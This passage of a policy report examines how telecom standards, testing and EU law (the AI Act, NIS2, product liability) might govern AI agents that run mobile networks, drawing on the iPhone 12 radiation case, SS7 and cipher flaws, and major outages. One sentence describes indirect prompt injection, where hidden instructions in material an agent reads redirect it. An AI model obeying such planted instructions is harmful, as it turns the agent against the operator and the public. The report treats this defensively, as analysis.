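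No public authority tests a phone before it goes on sale in the EU. In France, the spectrum agency ANFR instead collects devices unannounced from shops and warehouses and sends them to an accredited laboratory. Of the 86 devices in its 2024 results, 12 exceeded a limit. Manufacturers fixed seven with software updates, which ANFR checked, and the other five were withdrawn and recalled.

Those figures combine the compliant devices ANFR collected in 2024 with non-compliant ones from earlier years whose cases closed in 2024, so they don't mean that 14% of phones on sale are over the limit. But phones still fail regularly. *France*, a summary by the Chinese research institute CAICT, reports that nine of 80 devices exceeded the limits in ANFR's 2025 results, and CAICT lists four more phones for the first half of 2026. Without checks after sale, those phones would probably have stayed on the market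 unchanged.

### The iPhone 12 case

The iPhone 12 went on sale in Europe in October 2020, after Apple and an officially recognised assessor had found it within the limits. In July 2022, ANFR's laboratory measured a limb value of 5.6 W/kg. The European Commission's decision, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsbeslutning (EU) 2025/1760* (2025), describes the argument that followed, which was mostly about how to test the phone.

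Apple's Body Detect software lowers the phone's power when it senses movement, because a moving phone is probably in somebody's hand or pocket. On a table, the phone may transmit at higher power. Apple argued that the laboratory had clamped the phone too tightly for the software to sense movement, so the phone behaved as if it were on a table. The European standard contained no method for testing phones with such features. ANFR said that Apple hadn't mentioned a motion sensor in its technical file.

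Apple first proposed testing the phone 1 mm from the model body while Apple's own motorised device shook it. ANFR refused because the shaking was artificial and exposure was likely to be highest when the phone touched the body. In June 2023, Apple proposed keeping the phone against the model body and pressing the volume button every 20 seconds to trigger the software, and ANFR accepted. The laboratory then measured 5.74 W/kg, which was more than 40% over the limit and too high even with the measurement uncertainty of up to 30% that the standard allows.

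ANFR ordered the phone off the French market on 12 September 2023. Apple then offered an update that kept the phone at its lower power setting all the time. ANFR's *Apple iPhone 12* (2023) reports that tests confirmed the updated phone met the limb limit. Apple released the update in October, and ANFR lifted the ban on 15 December, according to ANFR's *IPhone 12 marketing can resume in France*.

At first, the update took effect only on French networks. Apple maintained that the phone complied with EU law, and Ireland's regulator agreed after reading Apple's documents, without testing a phone itself. Ireland's objection led to a Commission review, which upheld the French decision in August 2025. The Commission also rejected Apple's proprietary test tools, because a laboratory that relies on a manufacturer's undisclosed software is not measuring independently.

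In *Understanding iPhone 12 and SAR testing*, Apple still disputes the finding but says iOS 26 extends the update to all EU countries. By then, more than three years had passed since the first high reading, and Apple no longer supplied the model to the European market.

Apple reasonably argues that a phone lying on a table isn't heating anyone's hand. But ANFR also found that the phone did not always reduce its power enough when it sensed movement. The danger to users was probably small in any case, because the highest reading was about a seventh of the 40 W/kg from which the limb limit is derived, and the phone was transmitting at full power throughout the test.

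Regulators could face a similar argument over an AI agent. The iPhone's behaviour depended on what its software inferred about its surroundings, and Apple said the laboratory had triggered the wrong behaviour. The Commission never saw a full description of that software, but it could still reach a decision because nobody disputed the limit of 4 W/kg. In a dispute over an agent's decisions, the two sides would probably disagree about the limit as well as the test.

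### Security flaws in agreed designs

Telephone networks have used Signalling System No. 7 (SS7) to set up calls since the 1980s, and later began using it for roaming and text messages. When a Portuguese customer lands in Korea, for example, the Korean network uses SS7 to tell the customer's home network where to send calls. The designers assumed that only a small group of trusted operators would connect, so they gave the receiving network no reliable way to check who had sent an SS7 message or whether the sender had a legitimate reason for it.

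That assumption stopped being true as telecom markets opened and some operators rented their network addresses to other companies. Outsiders could locate subscribers or redirect their text messages. Researchers publicly demonstrated location tracking in 2008 and interception in 2014. In 2017, criminals in Germany used SS7 to obtain the codes that banks send by text message, and emptied customers' accounts.

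Equipment that followed the SS7 specifications exactly was still vulnerable, so even an accurate certificate of conformance would have offered no protection. Operators can filter suspicious messages, and GSMA publishes guidance on doing so, but each operator has to install and maintain its own filters. In April 2025, the British regulator Ofcom banned operators from renting out their SS7 addresses. The same year, the security company Enea reported that a surveillance firm had found a new way past the filters. Fully fixing the problem would mean retiring SS7, which is difficult while many networks still depend on it for 2G and 3G.

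The other two flaws were in secret ciphers. An ETSI group designed GEA-1 in the late 1990s to encrypt data on 2G phones. The cipher has a 64-bit key, so an attacker should have to try up to 2⁶⁴ possibilities. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021) found in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* that two of the cipher's three parts could start in only 2⁴⁰ combined states. This cut the work of breaking it by a factor of about 17 million, to that of breaking a 40-bit key.

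The researchers couldn't reproduce such a severe weakness by choosing similar components at random, and concluded that it was unlikely to be an accident. ETSI said export rules had limited GEA-1's strength. New phones were supposed to stop supporting the cipher in 2013, but the team still found it in several later models. A laboratory could easily have checked for this, since a phone signals to the network which ciphers it supports.

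ETSI also developed TETRA, a radio standard used by police, ambulance crews and some operators of railways and power grids. It shared TETRA's ciphers only with companies that agreed to keep them secret. In 2023, the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue extracted the ciphers from a radio and reported five vulnerabilities. One cipher, TEA1, accepted an 80-bit key but reduced it to 32 bits, leaving about 4.3 billion possible keys, which an ordinary computer could try in minutes. ETSI again cited export controls to explain the shortened key.

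TEA1 had been in use for more than 20 years by then. No software patch can strengthen it without changing the cipher, so its users have to switch to another cipher or add a second layer of encryption. In late 2023, ETSI's members decided to publish the TETRA ciphers, including newer ones, so outsiders could examine them.

In 2025, Midnight Blue reported that ETSI's fix for one of the 2023 flaws did not work. The firm also found that an end-to-end encryption product, the kind a TEA1 user might buy as a second layer, reduced its key from 128 bits to 56. ETSI's TETRA standard does not cover end-to-end encryption.

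Members of 3GPP did learn from one old mistake. In 2G, 3G and 4G, a phone sometimes sends its subscriber's permanent identity number unencrypted. Someone with a fake base station can collect these numbers and identify who is nearby. Police forces and criminals have used such equipment since the 1990s. In the first 5G release, completed in 2018, 3GPP added a way for the phone to encrypt the subscriber's part of the number, using a key that the home operator supplies.

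Operators can still leave this protection off. 3GPP's specification includes a "null scheme", which sends the number unencrypted, and phones use it if the operator has supplied no key. A phone that falls back to 4G also loses the protection. Operators can also choose not to use 5G's check for tampering with customers' data. A certificate may therefore show that a phone supports both features even though its owner benefits from neither. Several of the limits on machine learning in TS 28.105 are optional too, so operators could leave them off.

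### Outages caused by ordinary changes

Each of the three outages in the table began when staff or contractors made a planned change to a live network. Faults in agreed designs did not cause them.

| Outage | What triggered it | Duration | Emergency calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, Canada, July 2022 | Removal of a routing filter during an upgrade | About 26 hours | Many customers could not reach 911 |
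| AT&T, United States, February 2024 | A misconfigured piece of equipment | At least 12 hours | More than 25,000 calls failed |
| Optus, Australia, September 2025 | A firewall upgrade | More than 13 hours | 455 calls failed |

The AT&T outage shows how quickly a mistake can spread. According to the US regulator's investigation, *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage* (FCC, 2024), an employee connected the misconfigured equipment at 2:42 a.m. Other equipment passed the error on, and an automatic protection system shut down all network connections to contain it. By 2:45, that shutdown had cut off voice and 5G data for every AT&T mobile customer in the country.

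AT&T took nearly two hours to undo the change. Millions of phones then tried to reconnect at once and overwhelmed the systems that register them, so full recovery took at least another ten hours. The FCC counted more than 125 million affected devices and 92 million blocked calls. Police, fire and ambulance crews on FirstNet, the public-safety network that AT&T runs, were also cut off. Their service returned at about 5:00, but AT&T did not start notifying them of the outage until 5:53.

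A phone that has lost normal service can usually still call emergency services over any network it finds. During the AT&T outage, phones could do this if they connected to another company's towers, but not if they connected to AT&T's.

The equipment may well have met every relevant 3GPP specification, but its configuration did not follow AT&T's own procedures, which required review by a second engineer. The FCC also criticised AT&T's laboratory testing and its weak controls on who could approve changes to the core network.

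Xona Partners, a consultancy that investigated the Rogers outage for Canada's telecom regulator, found a similar mixture of causes. Without the filter, a flood of routing information reached the core routers and crashed them. More than 12 million customers lost service. Engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because they relied on the failed network to reach its equipment. The base stations stayed on air, so many phones remained attached to Rogers and did not look for another network when their owners dialled 911.

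Rogers initially rated the upgrade high risk. After the first five of its seven phases went well, the company's risk-assessment algorithm changed the rating to low, and the sixth phase brought down the network. An operator could make the same mistake by giving an agent more freedom after a run of easy successes.

Ordinary calls on the Optus network kept working while emergency calls failed across several states and territories, so the company's monitoring showed little sign of trouble. Staff did not act on early customer complaints. An independent review for the Optus board, led by Kerry Schott, found that the engineers had used the wrong procedure and had not first diverted calls around the firewall. At least two people died after emergency calls from their households failed, although it is hard to know whether an ambulance would have saved them.

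Conformance tests would not have prevented any of these outages, because the danger came from how people changed the equipment. But standards could have reduced the harm. A specification could require a base station to stop broadcasting when it loses contact with the core network, so that phones look for another operator. This would probably have helped Rogers customers reach 911. It wouldn't have helped Optus customers, because Optus base stations were still connecting ordinary calls. Their phones needed to retry failed emergency calls on another network.

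Switching off base stations also has a drawback. During the AT&T outage, the 4G network could still broadcast government emergency alerts, and AT&T received six to send out. If the base stations had been switched off, people nearby might have missed an alert unless their phones found another network in time.

Regulators have usually responded to outages with advice. After the 2024 outage, the FCC pointed operators to industry best practices collected by an advisory committee. In 2017, an error that the FCC considered probably avoidable left nearly all AT&T customers with 4G voice calling unable to reach 911 for five hours. In January 2026, an outage at Verizon lasted at least ten hours and affected millions of people, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026).

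People made all three changes in the table, and some of the missing precautions were simple. Software that blocked any change that hadn't had a second review might have prevented the AT&T outage. An AI agent subject to that kind of block could be safer than a tired engineer at 2:42 in the morning, but an agent without it could make the same mistake faster and in more places.

### Conditions for success

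An agreed measurement clearly helped with radio exposure, but it can't be the whole explanation. Cryptographers can also measure the strength of a cipher, but secrecy kept most of them from examining GEA-1 and TEA1. Once they had the designs, they found the weaknesses. An outside laboratory could test an iPhone's radio exposure without Apple's permission, although Apple's secrecy about its software made the test harder.

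| Case | Could outsiders check? | Who had to act? | How long did repair take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 12 | Yes, by buying a phone | Apple | 15 months in France, more than three years across the EU |
| SS7 | Yes, once they had access to the network | Operators worldwide | Unfinished 18 years after the first public demonstration |
| GEA-1 | Not while the design was secret | Makers of phones and radio chips | About 15 years to a ban, and longer to remove it from phones |
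| TETRA's TEA1 | Not until 2023 | Each radio network that used it | Unfinished |
| The three outages | Mostly afterwards | One operator each time | Hours, though similar failures recur |

The interests of the people who set the limit also matter. ICNIRP gains nothing if a phone passes. The designers of GEA-1 and TEA1 had to satisfy governments that did not want strong encryption exported. Agreement among those involved did not protect the public, who had no way of knowing how much strength the designers had given up. Something similar could happen if suppliers of network agents set the pass mark for their own products.

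Fixes came fastest when one company could make them and had a strong reason to. Apple could update millions of phones at once, but it offered the update only when it faced losing sales in France. No single company can fix SS7. An operator that pays for better filters only partly protects its customers, because they also depend on networks abroad, so each operator has some reason to wait for the others.

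Agents that work inside one operator's network meet this last condition fairly well, because the operator can switch them off or limit what they do. Agents that deal with other companies' agents are more like SS7. If the first protocol for these agents lets them trust any message from a recognised partner, operators may still be working around that decision in the 2050s.

Checking agents will also be harder than checking phones, because a few samples reveal much less about how an agent will behave. A regulator could instead measure whether emergency calls get through, by placing test calls across live networks and requiring operators to report every real emergency call that fails, along with any recent change an agent made to that part of the network. Test calls in the affected states would have caught the Optus failure within minutes, even while ordinary calls were still going through.

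## What makes a standard binding, and who enforces it?

A regulator can require test calls or reports of failed emergency calls only if a law or licence gives it that power. Standards bodies such as ETSI can publish specifications, but they cannot inspect a network, fine an operator or switch off an agent. Their standards become binding when a customer or a public authority requires them.

### How a voluntary standard becomes an obligation

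A standard most often becomes binding through a purchase contract. An operator's tender for base stations may require compliance with a particular 3GPP release, and a supplier that signs the contract must then comply. If the product falls short, the operator can reject it, withhold payment or sue. Only the two companies can enforce the contract, though, and they can drop a requirement without telling the public.

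An operator must also meet the conditions of its licence or, in the EU, of a general authorisation that covers all operators. EU telecoms law requires voice providers to take all necessary measures to keep emergency calls available, whether the threat comes from a person, a script or an agent. The national regulator can demand information, impose fines and order the operator to fix a problem. After serious or repeated breaches, the regulator can stop the operator from providing a service, but that would cut off the customers the regulator is trying to protect, so ordering the operator to disable one agent would usually make more sense.

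Equipment approval controls what companies may sell. Under the EU's Radio Equipment Directive, the manufacturer of a phone or base station declares that it meets rules on safety, interference and use of the radio spectrum. Authorities can then test the product, order a recall or ban sales, as France did with the iPhone 12. But approval covers the equipment as sold, not an rApp that another company adds later.

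Legislators can also refer to a standard in law. EU telecoms law lets the European Commission make a standard compulsory, but only as far as interoperability and users' freedom of choice strictly require. More often, EU law sets a broad requirement and companies use a harmonised standard to show that they meet it. They may choose another method, but then have to prove that it meets the requirement.

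International trade rules bind governments rather than companies. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, a government that regulates a product must generally base its rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. In 2002, Peru won a case against an EU rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, because an international food standard allowed the name for others too. A country that invented its own format for agents' identities could face a similar complaint if ITU-T had already agreed a suitable one.

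| Route | Who enforces it | Strongest remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | The buyer | Rejecting the product, or damages |
| Operator licence | Telecoms regulator | Fines, orders and, rarely, an end to the service |
| Equipment approval | Market surveillance authority | Sales ban and recall |
| Reference in law | The authority named in that law | Varies, but often fines and withdrawal |
| Trade rules | Another government, through the WTO | Trade retaliation |

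### Is a network agent "high-risk" under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act places its main obligations on high-risk systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure (Annex III, point 2). The provider of such a system must manage its risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate and secure. National authorities can order corrections or take the system off the market, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But providers in this category assess their own compliance, so even a high-risk network agent would not need testing by an outside laboratory.

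The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, redefines "safety component". AI qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or automation, qualifies only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

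The European Commission published draft guidelines in May. Their examples, in *Critical Infrastructure*, suggest that the Act may not cover many network agents. The Commission excludes AI that manages trouble tickets, predicts network load or optimises the network, because it sees no direct safety function in those tasks, but it does include AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, which adjusts capacity around festivals, would probably count as optimisation.

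The case for covering some agents depends on what happens when they fail. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that this part of the definition can capture systems that at first seem unrelated to safety. Switching off the mountain cell, for example, could prevent somebody from calling an ambulance.

Among its other examples, the Commission classifies one traffic control system as high-risk, partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances. It excludes from the high-risk category a system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid because the link to harm isn't direct, even though a bad forecast could disrupt supply. It also excludes AI that warns grid engineers of possible outages, since the engineers decide what to do and a false warning creates no outage. That reasoning would also exclude an agent that only gives advice, but not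 one that reconfigures cells by itself.

| What the AI does | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts trouble tickets | Not high-risk | One of the Commission's examples |
| Recommends repairs to an engineer | Probably not high-risk | The engineer decides |
| Switches cells off to save energy | Probably not high-risk, but arguable | Its purpose is efficiency, but its failure could block emergency calls |
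| Blocks other agents' changes if they would cut emergency coverage | Possibly high-risk | Its purpose is to prevent harm |
| Controls a data centre's fire alarms | High-risk | One of the Commission's examples |

The fourth row could have a perverse effect, because a supplier that adds an AI safety monitor might take on legal duties that do not apply to the agent it monitors. The supplier could avoid those duties by building the monitor with simple fixed rules instead of AI, which would often be the better design.

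Classification also depends on who uses the agent. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft covers only organisations that a government has designated "critical entities" under a separate resilience directive. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one operator and not at another. An operator doesn't have to tell its suppliers that it has been designated, but it can demand high-risk compliance in its procurement documents, so the requirements may bind suppliers through contracts.

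The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, so regulators have some room to disagree with the draft. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

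AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment, such as some radio equipment. Under the July amendments, this mostly no longer applies to base stations, because an assessment required only for reasons such as spectrum use or interference doesn't count.

### Late standards, later deadlines

The high-risk rules were due to apply to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026. An amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the standards were late.

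In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for the necessary standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In October 2025, the organisations adopted emergency measures. If national members approve a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC can publish it without the usual final vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The committee will address members' comments in the next version, so a standard could take legal effect before the committee has resolved known objections.

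The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that CEN and CENELEC also asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups of experts who were already active. The law firm CMS says several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It sets out how a provider should organise its quality management. A provider that follows it is presumed to meet the EU AI Act's rules on quality management, but the presumption doesn't cover how the provider's agent behaves.

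| Standard | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Harmonised since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent to members in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229, parts 1 and 3 | Logging and human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Draft, with publication planned for January 2027 |
| EN 304 223 | Baseline cybersecurity for AI | Published by ETSI in December 2025, but not harmonised |

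EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the cybersecurity draft is published on schedule on 12 January 2027 and takes as long, it will have legal effect by about mid-April, less than eight months before the rules apply. Human oversight is more important than cybersecurity for agents, but the standard for it is still in development, according to Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a list from Luxembourg's government.

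The Act will cover an agent system already in use only if its design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. Replacing an agent's language model might well count as such a change, which would give an operator a reason to keep an outdated model.

### ETSI's AI security standard

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is more directly useful for securing an agent today. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* says the standard addresses risks including poisoned training data and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI will read. RAN Guardian could face that attack because it reads social media.

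EN 304 223 is a full European standard, but following it gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act. EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists "None" under related directives or regulations in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). An operator can still make EN 304 223 binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

### Cybersecurity laws that already reach operators

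NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of important services, may affect network agents sooner than the AI Act. *Annex I Sectors of high criticality* reproduces the directive's list of sectors, which includes providers of public communications networks. These providers must manage risks to their systems, including risks from suppliers. NIS2 covers accidents as well as attacks, so it applies to a serious outage caused by an agent. The provider must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours.

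Under the national laws that implement NIS2, authorities can inspect an operator, order a security audit and issue binding instructions. The maximum fine for the largest operators is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. NIS2 doesn't specify which decisions an agent may make alone, but a regulator could reasonably ask why an agent had permission to shut down half a city's cells. The Commission's proposed amendments to NIS2 were still under negotiation in August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

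The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products, including software. It lists network management systems among the "important" products that face stricter assessment, so it will probably cover many agents that suppliers sell to operators. An agent that an operator builds only for its own use is probably not covered. The main obligations start in December 2027, and authorities will be able to order recalls. Suppliers must already report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

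Standards supporting the Cyber Resilience Act are also late. The first came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. A high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act will also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

### Should private bodies decide what risk is acceptable?

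Legislators left some of the hardest questions in the AI Act open. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its remaining risks must be "acceptable". If a standard for network agents tolerated one lost emergency call in 100,000, the committee that wrote it would have decided how to weigh lives against cost. Critics object that elected legislators should make such choices, not committees made up largely of people from the companies concerned.

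Harmonised standards are voluntary in law but less so in practice. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with people at 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls them "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". A small supplier that chose another way to comply would need its own experts and lawyers to defend it.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice considered a dispute about stone that had swollen under a youth centre in Dublin and cracked the building. The contract referred to a harmonised standard, and the Court held that such a standard is part of EU law, even though a private organisation wrote it. The Court relied partly on the Commission's role in requesting the standard and publishing its reference.

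If standards are part of the law, people should presumably be able to read them. ETSI's standards are free, but most CEN and CENELEC standards are for sale. In 2022, the Court considered standards for cigarette tests that EU law required but the EU had not published in its Official Journal. It held that these standards could bind manufacturers with access to them, but not the general public. In 2024, it ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that the Commission had wrongly refused two campaign groups access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. It found that the public interest in knowing the law outweighed the Commission's reasons for refusing.

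Private standards bodies don't have the final word. The European Commission requests the standards and, according to its *General FAQ*, checks their substance against the AI Act before giving them legal effect. The European Parliament and member states can also object formally. This oversight is strong when the law is precise. If a law limited exposure to 2 watts per kilogram, an official could easily reject a standard that allowed 3. But an official who checks a standard against the word "acceptable" has much less to go on, so the committee's figure is likely to stand.

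Transparency is also still a problem. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions behave, followed questions about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports the latest step, on 27 November, when Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness. Public minutes would help outsiders see who had argued for a particular limit, but the same people would still write the standards.

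A better division of labour is possible for network agents. Legislators or the telecoms regulator could set the maximum acceptable loss of emergency calls, and engineers could then specify how to measure that loss. Limits on radio exposure already work this way.

### The United States, Britain and China

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act's high-risk rules for network agents. NIST, the government's measurement and standards agency, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It supports industry-led standards and open protocols, and studies agents' security and identity. NIST can't inspect or fine anyone, so its guidance becomes binding only through a contract or another agency's rules.

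The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) mostly uses its powers after something has gone wrong. A mobile operator must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering a large outage. The FCC can investigate, fine the operator or negotiate a settlement with binding conditions. T-Mobile agreed to pay $19.5 million after an outage in June 2020 during which more than 20,000 emergency calls failed. The FCC would have the same powers if an agent had caused the outage, and it wouldn't need to decide whether the agent was a "safety component".

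The White House has concentrated on AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments under its Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). According to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

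Those standards could improve the models that network agents run on. But none of the six is a conventional mobile operator, though SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network. An auditor might confirm that a developer tests its models carefully without learning that an operator has given one of them control of a city's base stations.

Britain has a clearer regime for operators. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires them to prepare for "security compromises", which include anything that harms a network's availability or performance, not only attacks. The government's code of practice isn't binding, but Ofcom takes it into account and can ask an operator to explain why it didn't follow the code. Fines can reach 10% of relevant turnover. Ofcom also enforces separate rules on emergency calls, and in 2024 it fined BT £17.5 million under them after a configuration error caused nearly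 14,000 call attempts to fail.

Chinese law separates mandatory national standards from recommended ones. Standards for how agents identify themselves and communicate appear to be mostly recommended so far, but the government can make a recommended standard binding by citing it in a regulation. The industry ministry also licenses equipment before it may connect to public networks, and the three main operators are state-owned, so officials have several ways to impose a standard without a new law on agents.

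### Who answers when a certified agent causes an outage?

Suppose a certified agent switches off the mountain cell, and an injured driver dies because nobody can call an ambulance. The operator would normally be held responsible first, because it holds the licence, chose the agent and decided what the agent could do. The regulator might reduce a fine because the agent was certified, but the operator would still have to keep emergency calls working. Customers also deal with the operator, even when another company is at fault. In December 2018, an expired security certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for millions of customers of O2 in Britain and SoftBank in Japan, and those customers had no contract with Ericsson.

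The operator could then try to recover its losses from the agent's vendor. Supply contracts often cap damages, so the vendor might pay much less than the outage cost. The vendor might also argue that the operator caused the failure by giving the agent a vague goal or too many permissions. A log of the agent's instructions and actions would be the best evidence for either side.

In the EU, the driver's family may also be able to claim under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a product has to prove that it was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence or has broken mandatory safety rules. The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not the income a shop loses when its card terminal goes offline.

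A certificate would help the vendor but would not settle the case. In the dispute over the Dublin youth centre, the Court of Justice held that the presumption created by a harmonised standard did not bind a national court deciding whether the stone was good enough under the contract. A vendor can also be liable for defects that its own later updates introduce, whatever the laboratory found in the original version.

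Model developers are further from the outage and have more ways to protect themselves. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that under the Commission's draft, providers of general language-model services and agent platforms that want to avoid the stricter duties should consistently rule out high-risk uses in their documents and contracts. A company that turns such a service into a high-risk system becomes responsible for it as the provider. If the original developer clearly ruled out that use, it doesn't have to hand over the documentation that other developers must share.

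This could leave the vendor or operator responsible for a model it can't examine. When a developer supplies a model for a high-risk system, the AI Act requires a written agreement on the information and technical access the developer will provide, and breaking that rule can now lead to a fine. But if network agents aren't high-risk, the rule doesn't apply, and the operator gets only the information and access it can negotiate. The developer could still face a product liability claim as the maker of a defective component. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue for negligence involving AI.

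The test laboratory is the least likely to pay compensation. The closest precedent involves a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that certified the company's quality system, did not discover this. In 2017, the Court of Justice held that a certifying firm has no general duty to inspect products or make surprise visits, but must act if it has evidence that a product may break the rules. National law decides whether patients can claim compensation, and a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

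A laboratory that ignored a failed test could therefore be liable for what an agent did. But if the standard covered only the agent's messages, and the order to switch off the mountain cell was a valid message, the laboratory would have done the testing its customer paid for.

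## Would the telecom model work for AI agents outside telecoms?

Companies also use AI agents to write software, answer customers and pay invoices, usually in industries that have no equivalent of 3GPP and no approved test centres. Agents there can also send harmful decisions in valid messages, which conformance tests would miss, as they do in telecoms. Supporters of international standards still want agreed specifications, tests and certificates to help govern AI everywhere.

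### The case for standards

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) made the case for international standards before companies were deploying language-model agents. Governments that compete for AI companies may hesitate to regulate them strictly. International standards bodies already exist, know how to bring rival experts to agreement, and can spread the resulting standards without a new treaty. Governments can put those standards into regulations and purchase contracts. Multinational companies often follow one large country's rules everywhere to keep costs down, then lobby other governments to adopt them so that local competitors bear the same costs. DuPont did this after the United States restricted ozone-depleting chemicals.

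Cihon distinguishes between standards that companies follow for their own benefit and standards that somebody has to enforce. A phone maker that ignored 3GPP's specifications would have phones that couldn't connect, so nobody needs to enforce them. A pollution standard needs enforcement because a factory that ignores it saves money while its neighbours suffer the pollution.

Developers deciding whether to delay an agent for safety tests are more like the factory. Suppose there are two of them, and one developer's profit, in millions of dollars, depends on both their choices:

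| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 3 | 1 |
| Developer skips tests | 4 | 2 |

A developer earns 1 million more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and earn 2 million each, when they could have earned 3 million each by both testing. If a certificate is worth 2 million to a developer that tests, testing becomes the better choice whether or not the rival tests. This works only if auditors refuse the certificate to a developer that skips the tests.

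Companies sometimes pay for such certificates. In 2017, they held more than 360,000 for the environmental standard ISO 14001, although certifying one site could cost more than $100,000. Cihon admits that ISO 14001 hasn't solved the larger environmental problems and expects standards to be only part of the answer for AI. Standards have the most difficulty reaching practices furthest from a sale, such as safety procedures in basic research, because no customer asks to see them.

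Later writers have left much of this unsettled. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found general agreement that standards matter for the most advanced AI, but confusion about what kind of standard people meant. Brookings (2024) argued that the standards system needs to improve to deal with AI's effects on society, but warned governments that heavy involvement could damage the research-driven, adaptable process that makes the system useful.

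### The OSI comparison

In ITU's *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs*, Arnaud Taddei, who chairs ITU-T's security group, Study Group 17, compares the scope of the work to "that of the OSI model four decades ago". OSI, or Open Systems Interconnection, was the formal standards bodies' design for computer networking, which divided the job into seven layers. When someone sends an email, for example, one layer formats the message, another checks that all of it arrives, another finds a route and the lowest handles the electrical or radio signals. Engineers could in principle replace the radio link without changing the email program.

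ITU overstates OSI's role when it describes it as the basis for the systems that now support networks worldwide. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) describes OSI as a comprehensive plan from the late 1970s that would have prevented the internet as we know it if it had succeeded. It had powerful support. Almost every government actively opposed the internet protocols and saw them as non-standard American technology, according to *Untold Internet* (Internet Hall of Fame, 2015). Even the US government required OSI in its own network purchases from 1990, though it dropped the requirement in 1995. Procurement is one of the tools Cihon recommends, but it failed to establish OSI.

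The internet protocols, TCP/IP, were simpler, free to read and already running. The ARPANET, a research network funded by the US military, switched to them in January 1983, a year before the OSI model became an international standard. OSI's committees had also settled some disagreements by including everybody's preferred option. The OSI transport layer came in five classes, so two products could conform to the standard and still be unable to communicate.

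Historians and participants disagree about how much the committees were to blame. Noel Chiappa, an early internet engineer, calls Russell's history pretty accurate but thinks it dwells too much on the standards process. In his mailing-list reply *OSI* (2013), he gives more weight to TCP/IP's head start. A network of *n* computers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so one with 1,000 computers offers about 100 times as many as one with 100. Each new user therefore had more reason to choose the larger network.

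OSI's technology also had some merit. In 1992, the internet's architecture board chose an OSI protocol to replace part of TCP/IP. It announced the choice before the engineers had finished comparing the candidates, and they rebelled. Crocker (2013), who was on the IETF's steering group at the time, says in *OSI* that the protocol had a reasonable chance of winning a proper evaluation.
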